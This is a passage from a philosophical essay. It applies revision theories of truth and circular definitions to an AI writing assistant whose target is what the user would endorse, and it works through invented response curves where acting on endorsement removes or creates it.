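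Saul Kripke's 1975 theory, the main rival to revision theory, avoids the alternation. In it, a sentence may be true, false or neither. At the start, no sentence about truth has a value. "Snow is white" is true because snow is white, so at the next step "'snow is white' is true" becomes true as well, and so on. No step withdraws a value assigned earlier, so limit stages are unproblematic: they collect all the values assigned so far.

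The process ends when another step would add nothing. At that point "A is true" has the same value as A, for every sentence A. Kripke calls such an assignment a fixed point, but unlike the fixed points of a revision rule, it may leave some sentences without a truth value. The liar has no truth value in any of Kripke's fixed points. The truth-teller is true in some, false in others, and neither in the rest, including the *least* fixed point, which the process reaches when it starts with no sentences classified as true or false.

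One of Gupta and Belnap's objections is that if all of Kripke's fixed points are acceptable, the facts do not determine what "true" applies to, because they do not settle whether the truth-teller is true. One can reply by singling out one fixed point, such as the least.

Gupta and Belnap next object that Kripke's theory limits what the language can express. In the theory, the negation of a sentence that is neither true nor false is also neither. Suppose the language also has a stronger "not", which turns both "false" and "neither" into "true". A liar built with this word cannot be true or false, for the usual reason, and it cannot be neither, because it would then be true. Kripke's result that a fixed point always exists therefore fails for such a language. They concluded that the theory handles only a weak liar, and that in the genuine paradox, whatever value one gives the sentence implies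 that it has a different one.

They also objected that truth behaves strangely in Kripke's theory even where nothing is circular. In a popular version, the least fixed point assigns "neither" to "every sentence is either true or not true", even if the language contains no self-reference. They claimed that revision theory always treats truth classically in such cases. In 2010 Philip Kremer (not the Kremer who debated Cook) made this claim precise and tested it. Many three-valued theories passed his test, including one that uses a form of *supervaluation*, which counts a sentence as true if it comes out true however one fills in the missing values. The revision theory based on stability also passed, but Kremer argued that the one based on near stability fails. The objection therefore counts against one of Gupta and Belnap's own systems and does not favour revision theory in general.

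Rivello, in *Revision without revision sequences*, combines the two approaches. Like Kripke, he starts with no values assigned, then considers every way of filling in the missing values with true or false. He runs ordinary revision from each of these hypotheses through all the finite stages. A verdict becomes permanent if it settles on the same value from every hypothesis. He then repeats the procedure with only the hypotheses that respect the permanent verdicts, until no new verdicts become permanent. As in Kripke's construction, permanent verdicts only accumulate, so he needs no rule for unsettled verdicts. The resulting set of truths is also logically less complex than those of S* and S#.

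A puzzle of Gupta's shows the advantage of the combination. A₁ is the sentence "B is true", A₂ is "B is false", and B is "at most one of A₁ and A₂ is true". Since A₁ and A₂ contradict each other, B should be true, which makes A₁ true and A₂ false. Ordinary supervaluation settles none of the three, because some ways of filling in the values make A₁ and A₂ both true. Under revision, exactly one of A₁ and A₂ is true after one step, whatever the starting values, so B is true after two steps and all three values are correct after three. Rivello's procedure accepts these values in its first round.

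Rivello reports that his theory agrees with near stability on all the examples in Gupta and Belnap's book. But it doesn't settle the hemi-tautology, because two of the four starting hypotheses alternate forever, so neither sentence reaches a stable verdict from every start. A companion paper with the same main title, *Revision without revision sequences* (Rivello 2019), extends the method from truth to circular definitions in general.

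### What remains when the behaviours are finite in number

A writing assistant that either rewrites or comments raises only finitely many yes-or-no questions, as would one with a few dozen habits, so much of the technical dispute does not arise. The part of the theory that applies here is revision limited to finitely many steps, which Bruni (2015), in *Some remarks on the finite theory of revision*, describes as less known and less studied than the full theory.

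Limit stages are unnecessary in this setting. The philosopher Volker Halbach has considered a procedure that applies the revision rule to all hypotheses at once, keeps only the hypotheses that result, and repeats. For truth in the language of arithmetic, no hypothesis survives all the finite stages. With finitely many hypotheses, some always survive, and they are exactly the ones on cycles. For H, one round leaves 00 and 11. A sentence true on all the survivors is categorically true in S#. It may not be categorically true in S*, because some hypotheses, such as 01 for H, recur there only through free choice at limits.

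ω-inconsistency cannot arise either, since it takes infinitely many sentences. S# and S#N give the same verdicts once N is at least the longest path from any hypothesis into a cycle. With n questions that path is shorter than 2ⁿ steps, so a sufficient N always exists, though it may exceed what anyone can afford to test.

The disagreement between Cook and Kremer remains, because the hemi-tautology needs only two questions. Suppose a user's verdicts on two of the assistant's habits depend on each other in the same pattern. One combination of habits would then have her lasting approval, but an assistant that started from the wrong combination and revised both habits together would never reach it. Fully varied sequences would not help, because a real process has no limit stage at which to pick a new hypothesis, so someone would have to reset the assistant from outside.

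The choice between Kripke's approach and revision also matters for small cases. Revision settles all three sentences in Gupta's puzzle, while the least fixed point of ordinary supervaluation leaves them open. The value "neither" creates a further difficulty for an assistant. Suppose it may rewrite only if the user endorses rewriting, and she endorses rewriting only while it isn't happening. If her endorsement counts as neither present nor absent, the assistant doesn't rewrite. It has then treated "neither" as "no", as Gupta and Belnap's stronger "not" does. But because it isn't rewriting, she endorses rewriting after all.

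## Writing "what the principal would endorse" as a circular definition

An endorsement-based target can take the same form as the definition about Socrates, Plato and Aristotle:

E(x) =df the principal, in the state produced by a system that acts on E, approves of x.

E stands for endorsement, and x is a behaviour such as rewriting drafts. The definition is circular because the description of the system contains E. The definition, the curve and the two rules below are new constructions. The closest published work is about other concepts, mainly rational choice and value.

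The ground model contains the facts about the principal that do not depend on what falls under E. For the writing assistant, these are what each habit would do to the user and what she would approve of after living with it. They include facts about habits the assistant never adopts. A hypothesis h gives each behaviour the value 1 (endorsed) or 0 (not endorsed). The revision rule then takes three steps:

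1. From the hypothesis to a behaviour. If she endorses rewriting according to h, the assistant rewrites. Otherwise it only comments.
2. From the behaviour to a state. The user lives with that habit and changes, or doesn't.
3. From the state to a verdict. δ(h)(x) = 1 if she approves of x in that state, and 0 otherwise.

Step 1 has no counterpart in the revision rule for truth, because nobody has to act on a hypothesis about which sentences are true. The assistant has to act, so the designer must decide what it does if, according to h, the user would endorse both rewriting and commenting only, or neither. These defaults are part of the definition, so two designers with the same user but different defaults would have different revision rules.

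### A response curve and two rules

A user may want some drafts rewritten and not others. Let q be the share of drafts the assistant rewrites. The *response curve* r(q) is the share of drafts for which she would endorse rewriting after living with such an assistant. The earlier scores from −10 to +10 instead measured how strongly she approved of a habit.

There are two simple ways to turn this curve into a revision rule. Under the *yes-or-no rule*, the assistant rewrites every draft (the next q is 1) if r(q) exceeds 0.5, and otherwise rewrites none (the next q is 0). Under the *graded rule*, the next q equals r(q).

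Suppose r(q) = 0.7 + 0.1q. The user would endorse rewriting for 70% of drafts after using an assistant that only comments, and for 80% after using one that always rewrites. Both exceed 0.5, so the yes-or-no rule leads to rewriting from either start, which makes her endorsement of rewriting categorical.

The graded rule gives these values of q:

| Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
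| 0 | 0.7 | 0.77 | 0.777 | 0.7777 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.778 | 0.7778 |

The fixed point solves q = 0.7 + 0.1q, so q = 7/9, or about 0.78. The curve has a slope of 0.1, so each round shrinks the distance to the fixed point by a factor of ten. Falling curves and S-shaped curves can behave differently.

Strictly speaking, q never becomes stable here, because it approaches 7/9 without reaching it. The designer can avoid this with ordinary finite revision, by dividing the drafts into 100 kinds and asking a yes-or-no question about each. If the user's verdicts depend only on how many kinds the assistant rewrites, and r(q) is rounded to whole percentages, the sequence from 0 is 0, 70, 77, 78, 78. Graded values also have precedents in the wider theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists work by Campbell-Moore and others that uses revision sequences to model probabilities and degrees of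 belief.

Under the yes-or-no rule, the assistant rewrites every draft, including the fifth of drafts she would not endorse rewriting. The graded rule does better only if the assistant can tell which drafts she wants rewritten. If it rewrites a random 78% of drafts, it matches her wishes on only about 66% of them (0.78 × 0.78 + 0.22 × 0.22), while always rewriting matches her wishes on 80%.

Whether the circle is harmless depends on the threshold as well as on the user. Suppose a cautious designer raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75. An assistant that only comments then keeps commenting, because 0.7 is too low, and one that rewrites keeps rewriting, because 0.8 is high enough. The same curve now gives two self-confirming answers.

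### What the designer has to decide

"Approves of x" can refer to a single act or to a whole policy, and this choice can reverse the answer. Suppose the user writes 20 drafts a month, and each one the assistant rewrites saves her time worth 1 point. If it rewrites more than ten, she gets out of practice and loses 30 points, however many more it rewrites.

If the designer asks about one draft at a time, she endorses rewriting it, whether the assistant has only been commenting or has been rewriting all 20. In the first case, one rewrite gains her a point and loses her nothing. In the second, she is already out of practice and going down to 19 rewrites would not help, so rewriting the draft still gains her a point. The yes-or-no rule therefore leads to an assistant that always rewrites.

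If the designer asks about the policy of rewriting all 20 drafts, the user rejects it whether she starts from 0 or 20, because it gains her 20 points and loses her 30. The yes-or-no rule now leads to an assistant that never rewrites. Both verdicts are categorical, and they contradict each other. Neither habit is the best available, since rewriting exactly ten drafts would gain her 10 points and lose her none. The whole 30-point loss comes with the eleventh draft, and a user who starts from 0 or 20 is never asked about that draft.

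The circular target concerns lasting practices, so policies are the natural choice for x. But a user who clicks "accept" on a rewritten draft judges a single act, so such clicks are data for a different definition, in which x is an act.

The timing of the verdict also matters. If the assistant rewrites for a year and then comments for a week, her verdict at the end of that week still largely reflects her lack of practice. The verdict depends on the assistant's past habits as well as its current one, so it isn't r(0). The proof that a finite process must settle or cycle then no longer applies. Waiting longer solves this, but each revision may then take months.

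Her judgment also depends on what she knows. She may not have noticed that she finds it harder to start a page, and seeing one of her January drafts next to an April one might change her mind. Since endorsement means considered approval, there is a good case for showing her the drafts. The definition would still be circular, though, because a person who has stopped writing may also be worse at judging whether a text sounds like her.

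Finally, the exposure can be actual or simulated. Actual exposure cannot test both starting points on the same person under equal conditions, because the first trial may have changed her before the second begins. Giving different users different habits avoids this problem, but measures an average curve rather than hers. In a simulation, a model predicts her verdict in each state, so the result is only as accurate as the model. Asking her in January to imagine April would tie the target to her earlier judgement.

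### How far the comparison with truth holds

On Gupta and Belnap's view, the meaning of "true" fixes its revision rule once the ground model is given. We can tell without an experiment that "Q is false" becomes true when Q is false. The meaning of E settles much less of its revision rule, because that rule also depends on causal facts about the principal. Formally, the ground model can include these facts, since it can contain facts of any kind. But they concern what she would approve of in circumstances that may never arise, and if there is no fact about what she would approve of, the revision rule gives no value.

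A circular definition can still be used to measure things. *Addressing circular definitions via systems of proofs* (Bruni 2019) gives the everyday example that an object measures one metre if it has the same length as something that measures one metre. To check the edge of a table, we assume that a ruler is one metre long and compare the table with it. The verdict about the table depends on a hypothesis about the ruler, much as the verdict on rewriting depends on a hypothesis about endorsement. The important difference is that treating rewriting as endorsed may change the user, whereas calling a table one metre long does not change its length.

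Measurement also adds noise. If the designer estimates r(0) from 100 drafts and the true value is 0.7, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is about 0.05. The threshold of 0.5 is about four standard errors away, so a wrong answer is very unlikely. If the true value is 0.52, the estimate will be 0.5 or lower almost four times in ten. The yes-or-no rule would then lead from the same hypothesis to rewriting in one trial and to comments in another, which does not happen in logical revision.

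Logical revision also doesn't happen in time. A logician can work out the liar's sequences from both starting values side by side while the ground model stays fixed. A user takes months to change, and meanwhile she may get a new job or become a better writer for unrelated reasons, which would shift the response curve itself.

One can ask whether E is a definition or only a model of how a user changes. The step from q to r(q) can be studied as an ordinary dynamical system, with the same fixed point at 0.78 and no reference to definitions. The same curve could also describe a user whose assistant has the simpler target of doing what she approves of today, and nothing would follow about which habit is right. Treating E as a definition adds the claim that rewriting belongs to the target if she endorses rewriting under every starting hypothesis.

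Bruni reports disagreement over whether revision yields such categorical information at all. One could argue that reasoning with a circular concept is inherently hypothetical, so drawing any categorical conclusion from it would be contradictory. He also allows that truth and rational action might be circular only because of how theorists formalise them, but takes no position on this.

The first doubt has little force for the harmless curve. The assistant has to do something with the draft, and it has the same reason to rewrite the draft whichever hypothesis it starts from. The second doubt is harder to dismiss, because a designer could have chosen the simpler, non-circular target. It seems fair to treat E as a definition when the designer works through all the hypotheses to find what the target requires. When the stages are successive months in one user's life, E is only a model of how she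 changes, since she lives through one sequence and nobody learns where the others would have led.

### Rational choice as a circular concept

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's list of applications of revision theory also includes vagueness, abstract objects, sets that contain themselves and a version of Zeno's paradox. It doesn't include a person's endorsement or the goals of AI systems. The closest topic on the list is rational decision.

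Chapuis (2003), in *An Application of Circular Definitions*, starts from situations where the concept of rational decision seems to lead to paradox, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. He thinks the main obstacle is that the players' decisions depend on one another. Game theorists often respond by assuming that players make occasional mistakes, or that they don't fully know that the other players are rational. Chapuis objects that an analysis without such restrictions would be more general. Gupta credits him with using finite circular definitions to build theories of rational choice for certain games, and considers these theories better than earlier ones in some important respects.

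Bruni gives a definition of this kind, on which an action is rational if it earns the player the most against some rational action of the other player. In his example, Alice and Bob are paid to click "like" or "dislike" on websites, and both earn more when they make the same choice. For each player, the best reply to "like" is "like", and the best reply to "dislike" is "dislike".

The outcome of the revisions depends heavily on the starting hypothesis. A hypothesis lists the rational actions for each player, and each revision swaps the two lists. If "like" is the only rational action for both players, it stays that way, and the same is true of "dislike". If "like" is rational for Alice and "dislike" for Bob, the two actions switch at every revision. If no action is rational for either player, none ever becomes rational, because there is no rational action to reply to.

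Bruni writes that one way to get a single answer from a circular definition is always to start from the empty hypothesis, as a state of ignorance. For Alice and Bob, this would make every action irrational forever. It works better for the writing assistant, which comments when the hypothesis endorses nothing. On the harmless curve, the assistant then switches to rewriting after one revision. With the cautious designer's 75% threshold, it would keep commenting. Starting from the empty hypothesis would then amount to a built-in preference for comments, which would need its own justification. The alternative Bruni describes is to accept only what holds from every starting hypothesis.

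In *Course notes on finite games and rational choice* (Bruni 2018), the players reason in a series of conditionals, such as "if this action is rational for the other player, then that one is rational for me". The notes treat equilibria as fixed points of revision. (A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of actions in which no player would gain by changing only her own.) The assistant's designer reasons in the same way, with conditionals such as "if the principal endorses rewriting, the assistant rewrites, and then she approves of this or that".

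Gupta's analysis of rational strategy covers games without ties, in which each player always has exactly one best reply. Bruni and Sillari (2018), in *A rational way of playing*, extend it to games with ties. They prove that in two-player games a certain revision-theoretic property corresponds exactly to *trembling-hand perfect* equilibrium, an equilibrium that still holds when players have a small chance of making mistakes. The assistant also faces a tie when r(q) is exactly 0.5, which the yes-or-no rule resolves in favour of comments. A designer who has only noisy estimates of r(q) would also want an answer that still holds under small errors.

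These precedents show that a theory of action can use a circular definition productively, but not that revision can handle preferences that change. Alice's best reply depends on Bob, but her payoffs are part of the ground model and stay the same throughout. In E, by contrast, what the principal wants may depend on the hypothesis.

Some theorists of rational choice would avoid the circle. Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, also starts from the analogy between truth and rational choice, but proposes a principle of acyclicity that blocks paradoxical self-referring reasoning. He defends the principle on grounds of coherence and uses decision-theoretic paradoxes to illustrate what can happen without it. For the assistant, such a principle would presumably mean that the verdict must not depend on the assistant's view of that verdict. The designer would then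 need an independent standard, such as a judgement made before the first session.

*Uncommon Belief in Rationality* (2024) quotes the game theorist Reinhard Selten, who thought that the natural way to look at games was step by step, without circular concepts. In an example from the paper, three players choose numbers from 1 to 10. A player who believes that the other two are rational can narrow her choice to between 1 and 5. If she believes that one of them is irrational and might choose anything, she can narrow it only to between 1 and 6. The process ends when there are no more choices to rule out.

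A designer can also use elimination for the assistant, starting with "always rewrite" and "never rewrite" as the possible policies. On the harmless curve, the user endorses rewriting under either policy, so the designer can rule out "never", which leaves "always". Elimination gives the same answer here as revision, without a circular definition. When elimination can't rule out either policy, revision is more informative because it distinguishes a user whose verdict keeps changing from one who confirms whatever the assistant does.

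### Circular definitions of "good"

Moral philosophers have discussed a related circle without using revision sequences. According to the fitting-attitudes analysis, something is good if there are reasons to have a positive attitude towards it. In the standard counterexample, a demon threatens to torture someone unless she admires a saucer of mud. She has a reason to admire the saucer, but it is still worthless.

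Garcia (2024), in *Circular Definitions of ‘Good’ and the Good of Circular Definitions*, defends a circular version that Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen proposed. This version adds that the reasons must come from whatever makes the thing valuable. The addition excludes the demon's threat, but the definition of value now mentions value. Garcia argues that it can still be informative, because a definition can show how concepts are related without reducing one to the others.

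The demon problem also arises for the writing assistant. A user who can no longer start a page alone has a strong reason to approve of rewriting, but that reason comes from her dependence and may have little to do with whether rewriting is good for her. E still counts her approval. A designer could copy the extra clause and count approval only when it rests on what makes rewriting good for her, but that would require a separate account of what is good for her, which an endorsement-based target was meant to make unnecessary.

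Garcia also discusses a test for harmful circularity, which Burgess illustrates with two definitions of a cow. The first says that something is a cow if King Charles *knows* that it is a cow. To confirm that he knows this, we must first confirm that it is a cow, so the definition doesn't help. The second replaces "knows" with "believes". It is still circular (and false), but we can find out what the king believes without examining the animal.

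E falls between the two. To find out whether the user approves of rewriting, we don't need to know whether rewriting is endorsed in the sense of E, but we do need to know which state she should be in, and that depends on E. A hypothesis about E supplies that information, so each step of revision passes the test, although the definition as a whole does not.

### Endorsing another person's judgement

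Research on AI alignment also contains a probabilistic notion of endorsement. One set of beliefs, P₁, endorses another, P₂, on a question X if

P₁(X | P₂ gives X probability p) = p.

Someone with beliefs P₁ endorses P₂ about X if she would adopt the probability P₂ assigns to X on learning it. Suppose Bob has looked at a coin and Alice has not. If she would become 99% confident of heads on learning that he is 99% confident, she endorses his belief about the coin. Similarly, an agent endorses another's choice if she would adopt it as her own.

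Unlike E, this concerns trust in a judgement rather than approval of a behaviour, and it is not circular, because Alice's trust does not affect the coin.

However, it draws a distinction that E lacks. Let P₁ be the user's beliefs in January, P₂ her beliefs in April, and X the claim that rewriting serves her well. If the January user would adopt the April verdict because the April user has tried the assistant, the change looks like learning. If she would dismiss it because the April user can no longer judge her own prose, the change looks more like damage. E counts the April verdict in both cases. A designer who wants to count only the first kind of change has to add that condition, and must then decide how much authority the January user should have over her later self.

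## When acting on an endorsement removes it

Suppose the user likes the assistant to rewrite her drafts occasionally, because it saves her an evening. When the assistant rewrites everything, the texts stop sounding like her and she wants it to stop. Her endorsement is *liar-like*, meaning that the assistant loses it by acting on it and regains it by stopping.

An invented response curve with this shape is

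r(q) = 0.9 − 0.8q.

She would endorse having 90% of her drafts rewritten after using an assistant that only comments, and 10% after using one that always rewrites.

### Flipping and settling

Under the yes-or-no rule, the assistant behaves like the liar sentence. If it has only been commenting, 0.9 exceeds the threshold of 0.5, so it starts rewriting every draft. Then 0.1 falls short of the threshold, so it goes back to commenting, and the cycle repeats forever. Raising the threshold to 0.75 doesn't stop this, because the assistant keeps switching at any threshold from 0.1 up to just under 0.9.

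The graded rule gives these values of q:

| Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.756 | 0.295 | 0.664 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.244 | 0.705 | 0.336 |

The fixed point is q = 0.5, the solution to q = 0.9 − 0.8q. Each round moves q to the other side of the fixed point, at 80% of the previous distance. From either start, q takes 18 rounds to come within one percentage point of 0.5. At three months per round, as in the January-to-April example, that is four and a half years. A designer who has already measured the curve can set q to 0.5 at once.

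A steeper curve is less forgiving. Let

r(q) = 1/(1 + e^(8(q − 0.5))).

Here she would endorse rewriting for 98% of drafts at q = 0, for half of them at q = 0.5 and for 2% at q = 1, with most of the drop around the middle. The fixed point is again 0.5, but the graded rule moves away from it, even from a start as close as 0.49:

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
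| q | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

Unless q starts at exactly 0.5, it eventually alternates between about 0.02 and 0.98. The graded rule has a slope of −2 at 0.5, so each round roughly doubles any small deviation from that value. In practice, the graded rule is hardly better than the yes-or-no rule.

Both curves have a fixed point, which the liar lacks. Any continuous falling curve meets the line r(q) = q exactly once, but a curve that jumps may miss it. Campbell-Moore (2021), in *Indeterminate Truth and Credences*, describes a traveller who knows that she will forget her passport if she is at least 50% confident of remembering it, because she will get on with other things. If she is less confident, she will worry about it and remember it. Her confidence should therefore be 1 if it is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so no value is a fixed point. A user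 with the same curve would want every draft rewritten if the assistant rewrites fewer than half of them, and none rewritten if it rewrites half or more.

### What a share of one half means

The equation r(0.5) = 0.5 means that after living with an assistant that rewrites half her drafts, the user would endorse rewriting for half of them. It doesn't establish that she endorses the assistant, which may rewrite the wrong ones. If the assistant rewrites exactly the drafts she would want rewritten, she has nothing to object to. If it tosses a coin for each draft, half of its rewrites are unwelcome, and so are half of its decisions to comment only.

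Even flipping a coin for each draft works better than always rewriting or never rewriting. On the gentler curve, an assistant that always rewrites does what she would endorse on only 10% of drafts. An assistant that never rewrites also gets only 10% right, because she would then want 90% of them rewritten. Flipping a coin gets 50% right, which is the most the assistant can achieve if it chooses at random which drafts to rewrite.

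The curve doesn't show whether she approves of the mix as a policy. She may like it because it keeps her in practice, or hate never knowing what she will get back.

Logicians have also given the liar the value one half. Leitgeb (2008), in *On the Probabilistic Convention T*, requires a sentence and the statement that it is true to have the same probability. If "L is true" has probability p, then L, which reads "L is not true", has probability 1 − p, so p = 1/2. Campbell-Moore, Horsten and Leitgeb (2018), in *Probability for the Revision Theory of Truth*, get the same value by counting how often a sentence is true in a revision sequence. They want a finer classification than "paradoxical" because a sentence that is true for long runs and false only at isolated stages also never settles, but it seems wrong to treat it just like the liar.

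Campbell-Moore and colleagues stress that these values are neither degrees of belief nor chances in the usual sense. They are not mixing proportions either. On the curve r(q) = 0.9 − 0.5q, the yes-or-no rule still flips at every stage, since r(0) = 0.9 and r(1) = 0.4, so "she endorses rewriting" holds at half of the stages. But the graded rule settles at 0.6, so a designer who took the frequency of one half as the right share of rewrites would choose the wrong mix for this user. The two numbers agree on the earlier curves only because those curves are symmetrical.

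A related question is how to sum up a sequence that never settles. Campbell-Moore (2019), in *Limits in the Revision Theory*, argues that if a probability converges to 1/2, its value at the limit stage should be 1/2, even if it never had that value before. If it flips between 0 and 1, her strictest rule allows only 0 or 1 at the limit. She considers it debatable whether 1/2 would be a better summary, and a weaker version of the rule permits it. The difference matters for the assistant because 0.5 is the value the graded rule approaches on the gentle curve, but only the midpoint between 0.02 and 0.98 on the steep one. An assistant that swings between those two values never spends a month near 0.5.

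One half is a more satisfying answer for a belief than for an action. In an example that Campbell-Moore's chapter takes from Hilary Greaves, Alice's boss prefers modest employees, and her chance of promotion is 1 − x if she believes to degree x that she will get it. At the fixed point, x = 0.5, her belief matches the chance exactly, which is all one can ask of a belief. The assistant at q = 0.5 may also match the user's overall demand for rewrites exactly, but still rewrite the wrong drafts.

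Campbell-Moore proposes an undecided state of mind that includes both 0 and 1 for the traveller with the passport, who has no fixed point. Revising either value gives the other, so the pair survives revision. When there are infinitely many possible values, a set can fail to survive, and she repairs this by adding limits. A designer can likewise keep both hypotheses about the user open, but the assistant still has to return the draft either rewritten or not.

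### Oughts that shift with the act

Many moral philosophers would object to such a target whatever the curve looks like. *Normative invariance* is the principle that whether an act is right, wrong or obligatory does not depend on whether the agent performs it. "Do what she would endorse" violates this principle whenever her verdict on a habit depends on whether the assistant has that habit.

Bykvist (2007), in *Violations of normative invariance*, argues that it is not paradoxical in itself for an act's rightness to depend on whether the act is performed, and that this dependence is not enough to make us reject a theory. The writing assistant example supports his view. If the user approves of whichever habit the assistant has, the target violates invariance, yet either habit satisfies the target. Neither habit does when the endorsement is liar-like, because rewriting is wrong if the assistant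 rewrites and commenting is wrong if it comments. The defect is that no available habit satisfies the target, and the violation of invariance is only part of the cause.

A defender of invariance can answer that an instruction should help before the agent acts, and that "rewrite, provided that you won't" doesn't help anyone. That seems right about the liar-like case when there are only two habits to choose from, and it is a reason to consider more options before giving up on the target.

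The same problem arises in decision theory. Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden call some decisions self-frustrating because making them gives the agent a reason to prefer the alternative. The standard example is Death in Damascus, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in 1978. A man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. Death follows an appointment book based on very reliable predictions of where people will be. If the man decides to flee to Aleppo, he has strong evidence that Death will be waiting there and that he would survive in Damascus. If he decides to stay, he has equally strong evidence in favour of Aleppo.

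The philosopher James Joyce has argued that the man should keep deliberating until he is so unsure of his own choice that both cities look equally good, and may then pick either. Another reply is that he should toss a coin. If Death cannot predict the coin, the man's chance of survival rises from almost nothing to one half, much as the assistant's coin raises its chance of success from 10% to 50%.

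The assistant is better placed than the man in two ways. Its habit changes the user's mind, so a designer can measure the effect, whereas the man's choice is only evidence about where Death will be, because the appointment book is already complete. The assistant also handles hundreds of drafts and can treat them differently, while the man chooses only once.

### Verdicts that survive the oscillation

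One verdict can oscillate while the others settle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a liar sentence to the three sentences about one another that settle on 110 (true, true, false). The liar sentence keeps alternating between true and false, but the other three still settle on 110.

The assistant's case can work the same way. Let R be rewriting, K keeping a copy of the user's original draft, and S sending the finished text without asking her. Suppose the user endorses K and rejects S whatever the assistant does, while her verdict on R is liar-like. The digits below give R, K and S in that order.

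| Start | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 110 | 010 | 110 | 010 |
| 111 | 010 | 110 | 010 | 110 |

All eight starting hypotheses lead to the same alternation between 110 and 010, so K is categorically endorsed and S is categorically rejected. The designer can require K and forbid S without knowing what to do about R.

She rejects S whether the assistant only comments on her text or rewrites it, but her reasons may change. When it only comments, the text is her own and she wants to give it a last look. When it rewrites, she wants to check that the text still sounds like her.

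A quantity can also oscillate within useful limits. In Campbell-Moore's chapter, a golfer thinks there is a 1% chance that her confidence will undermine her shot in the way the traveller's does, and otherwise gives herself a 50% chance of success. Her confidence can never settle, but revision only moves it between 0.495 and 0.505, so it would be absurd to say that she has no idea how likely she is to succeed.

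How much is settled in the assistant's case depends on the curve. Suppose the drafts fall into 100 equally common kinds, which the user ranks by how willingly she hands them over, from routine emails down to personal letters. The ranking stays fixed and only the cut-off moves, so if she endorses rewriting 30 kinds, they are always the top 30. On the gentle curve, with r(q) rounded to whole percentages, every sequence eventually stays at 50 kinds, alternates between 49 and 51, or alternates between 48 and 52. The top 48 kinds are therefore categorically endorsed, the bottom 48 are categorically rejected, and the four in the middle are open. On the steep curve the count can alternate between 2 and 98, so only the top two and bottom two kinds are settled and the other 96 are open.

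### Describing the options more finely

On the gentle curve, asking about 100 kinds of draft instead of "rewriting" in general almost removes the paradox. Finer description works even better if the user's verdict on each kind doesn't depend on how much else the assistant rewrites. Suppose she always wants her emails rewritten and never her letters. If she is asked about rewriting in general while the assistant only comments, she thinks of the emails she would love to hand over and endorses rewriting. If she is asked again once the assistant rewrites everything, she thinks of the letters it has spoiled and rejects rewriting. Her separate verdicts on emails and letters never change, so the paradox came only from asking about both together.

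On the steep curve, the number of kinds the user would endorse depends heavily on the total the assistant rewrites, and dividing edits into kinds doesn't help much if the assistant revises all of them at once. It can instead revise one kind at a time, as with the hemi-tautology. Starting from comments only, it goes down the ranking and lets the user adjust after each change. When it rewrites 49 kinds, she would endorse 52, so it adds the fiftieth. She would then endorse exactly 50, so it stops. At three months per adjustment, 50 steps would take more than twelve years, so a designer would want to begin with large groups of kinds and take small steps only near the middle.

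For some users, dividing the question by kind of task doesn't help. A user might resent whatever the assistant does without being asked, but miss it once it stops. She then endorses the rewriting of her emails only while the assistant leaves them alone, and the same goes for her letters. Asking about emails and letters separately gives two liar-like cases instead of one, and dividing further gives one for each kind of task.

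The designer can tell these cases apart by asking whether at least one combination of the newly described behaviours keeps her endorsement once the assistant adopts it. If so, the finer description has revealed a fixed point that the coarse question obscured. Otherwise, the paradox recurs under the finer description. To be useful, a description has to use features that the assistant can recognise without already knowing her verdict, such as whether the draft is an email or a letter. This excludes "Rewrite exactly those drafts for which she endorses rewriting", which would keep her endorsement whatever she is like but only restates the target.

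Frequency can be one of these features. "Rewrite two drafts in ten" is a policy the user can try and judge as a whole. If she is content with it, the matter is settled, even if she complains about particular drafts. But she may reject every frequency after living with it, perhaps because she always ends up wanting more rewriting or less, in which case the paradox arises for policies instead of acts.

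### Mixing, alternating and asking

If no finer description helps, a fixed mix is better than either pure habit. The mix is safest if the designer sets the share and then stops revising it. On the steep curve, if the assistant keeps rewriting 49% of the user's drafts, she would endorse rewriting 52%, a small mismatch. The problems in the table began when the assistant kept following her latest verdict.

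Alternating between the two habits does no better on average. Suppose the user on the gentle curve takes three months to adjust, at an even pace. If the assistant also switches every three months, the share of drafts on which it does what she would endorse falls from 90% to 10% within each period and averages 50%, the same as with the coin. If it switches once a year, the share stays at 10% for nine months out of twelve and averages 20%. If it switches very often, say every other day, the result is effectively a mix, since she never has time to get used to either habit. One advantage of a schedule over the coin is that she can plan around it and save her emails for the rewriting days.

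Whether asking the user helps depends on the question. Her answer to "Would you like more rewriting?" reflects only her current state. If she asks for 20% and gets it, then after a few months on the gentle curve she would endorse rewriting for 74% of her drafts. Following each new answer amounts to applying the graded rule again. It is more promising to tell her that she tends to want rewriting when it is rare and to resent it when it is constant. She might then choose a share and accept some irritation in order to stay in practice. Knowing the pattern may also change the curve, so the designer can't assume that the old measurements still apply.

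Finally, the assistant can rewrite a draft only when she requests it. It then no longer acts on a prediction of what she endorses, and if the number of rewrites rises and falls over the months, that at least results from her own choices. However, each request concerns a single draft, so the earlier user with 20 drafts a month, who endorsed each rewrite but not the policy of rewriting all 20, would request all of them. A limit of ten rewrites a month that she sets in advance would help her.

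## When acting on an endorsement creates it

If the assistant rewrites a user's drafts for long enough, she may stop polishing them herself, stop minding whose sentences they are, and come to approve of rewriting. If it only comments, she may learn to fix her own sentences and come to prefer comments. Her endorsement of rewriting is then *truth-teller-like*. Whether the assistant assumes she endorses rewriting or assumes she doesn't, acting on the assumption makes it true.

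An invented response curve with this shape is

r(q) = 1/(1 + e^(−8(q − 0.5))).

This is the steep curve from the liar-like case, flipped so that it rises. The user would endorse rewriting 2% of her drafts at q = 0, half at q = 0.5 and 98% at q = 1.

### Two outcomes and a tipping point

Under the yes-or-no rule with a threshold of 0.5, an assistant that comments keeps commenting because 0.02 is below the threshold, and one that rewrites keeps rewriting because 0.98 is above it. Thresholds of 0.25 and 0.75 give the same results.

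The graded rule gives these values from two starting points that are almost the same:

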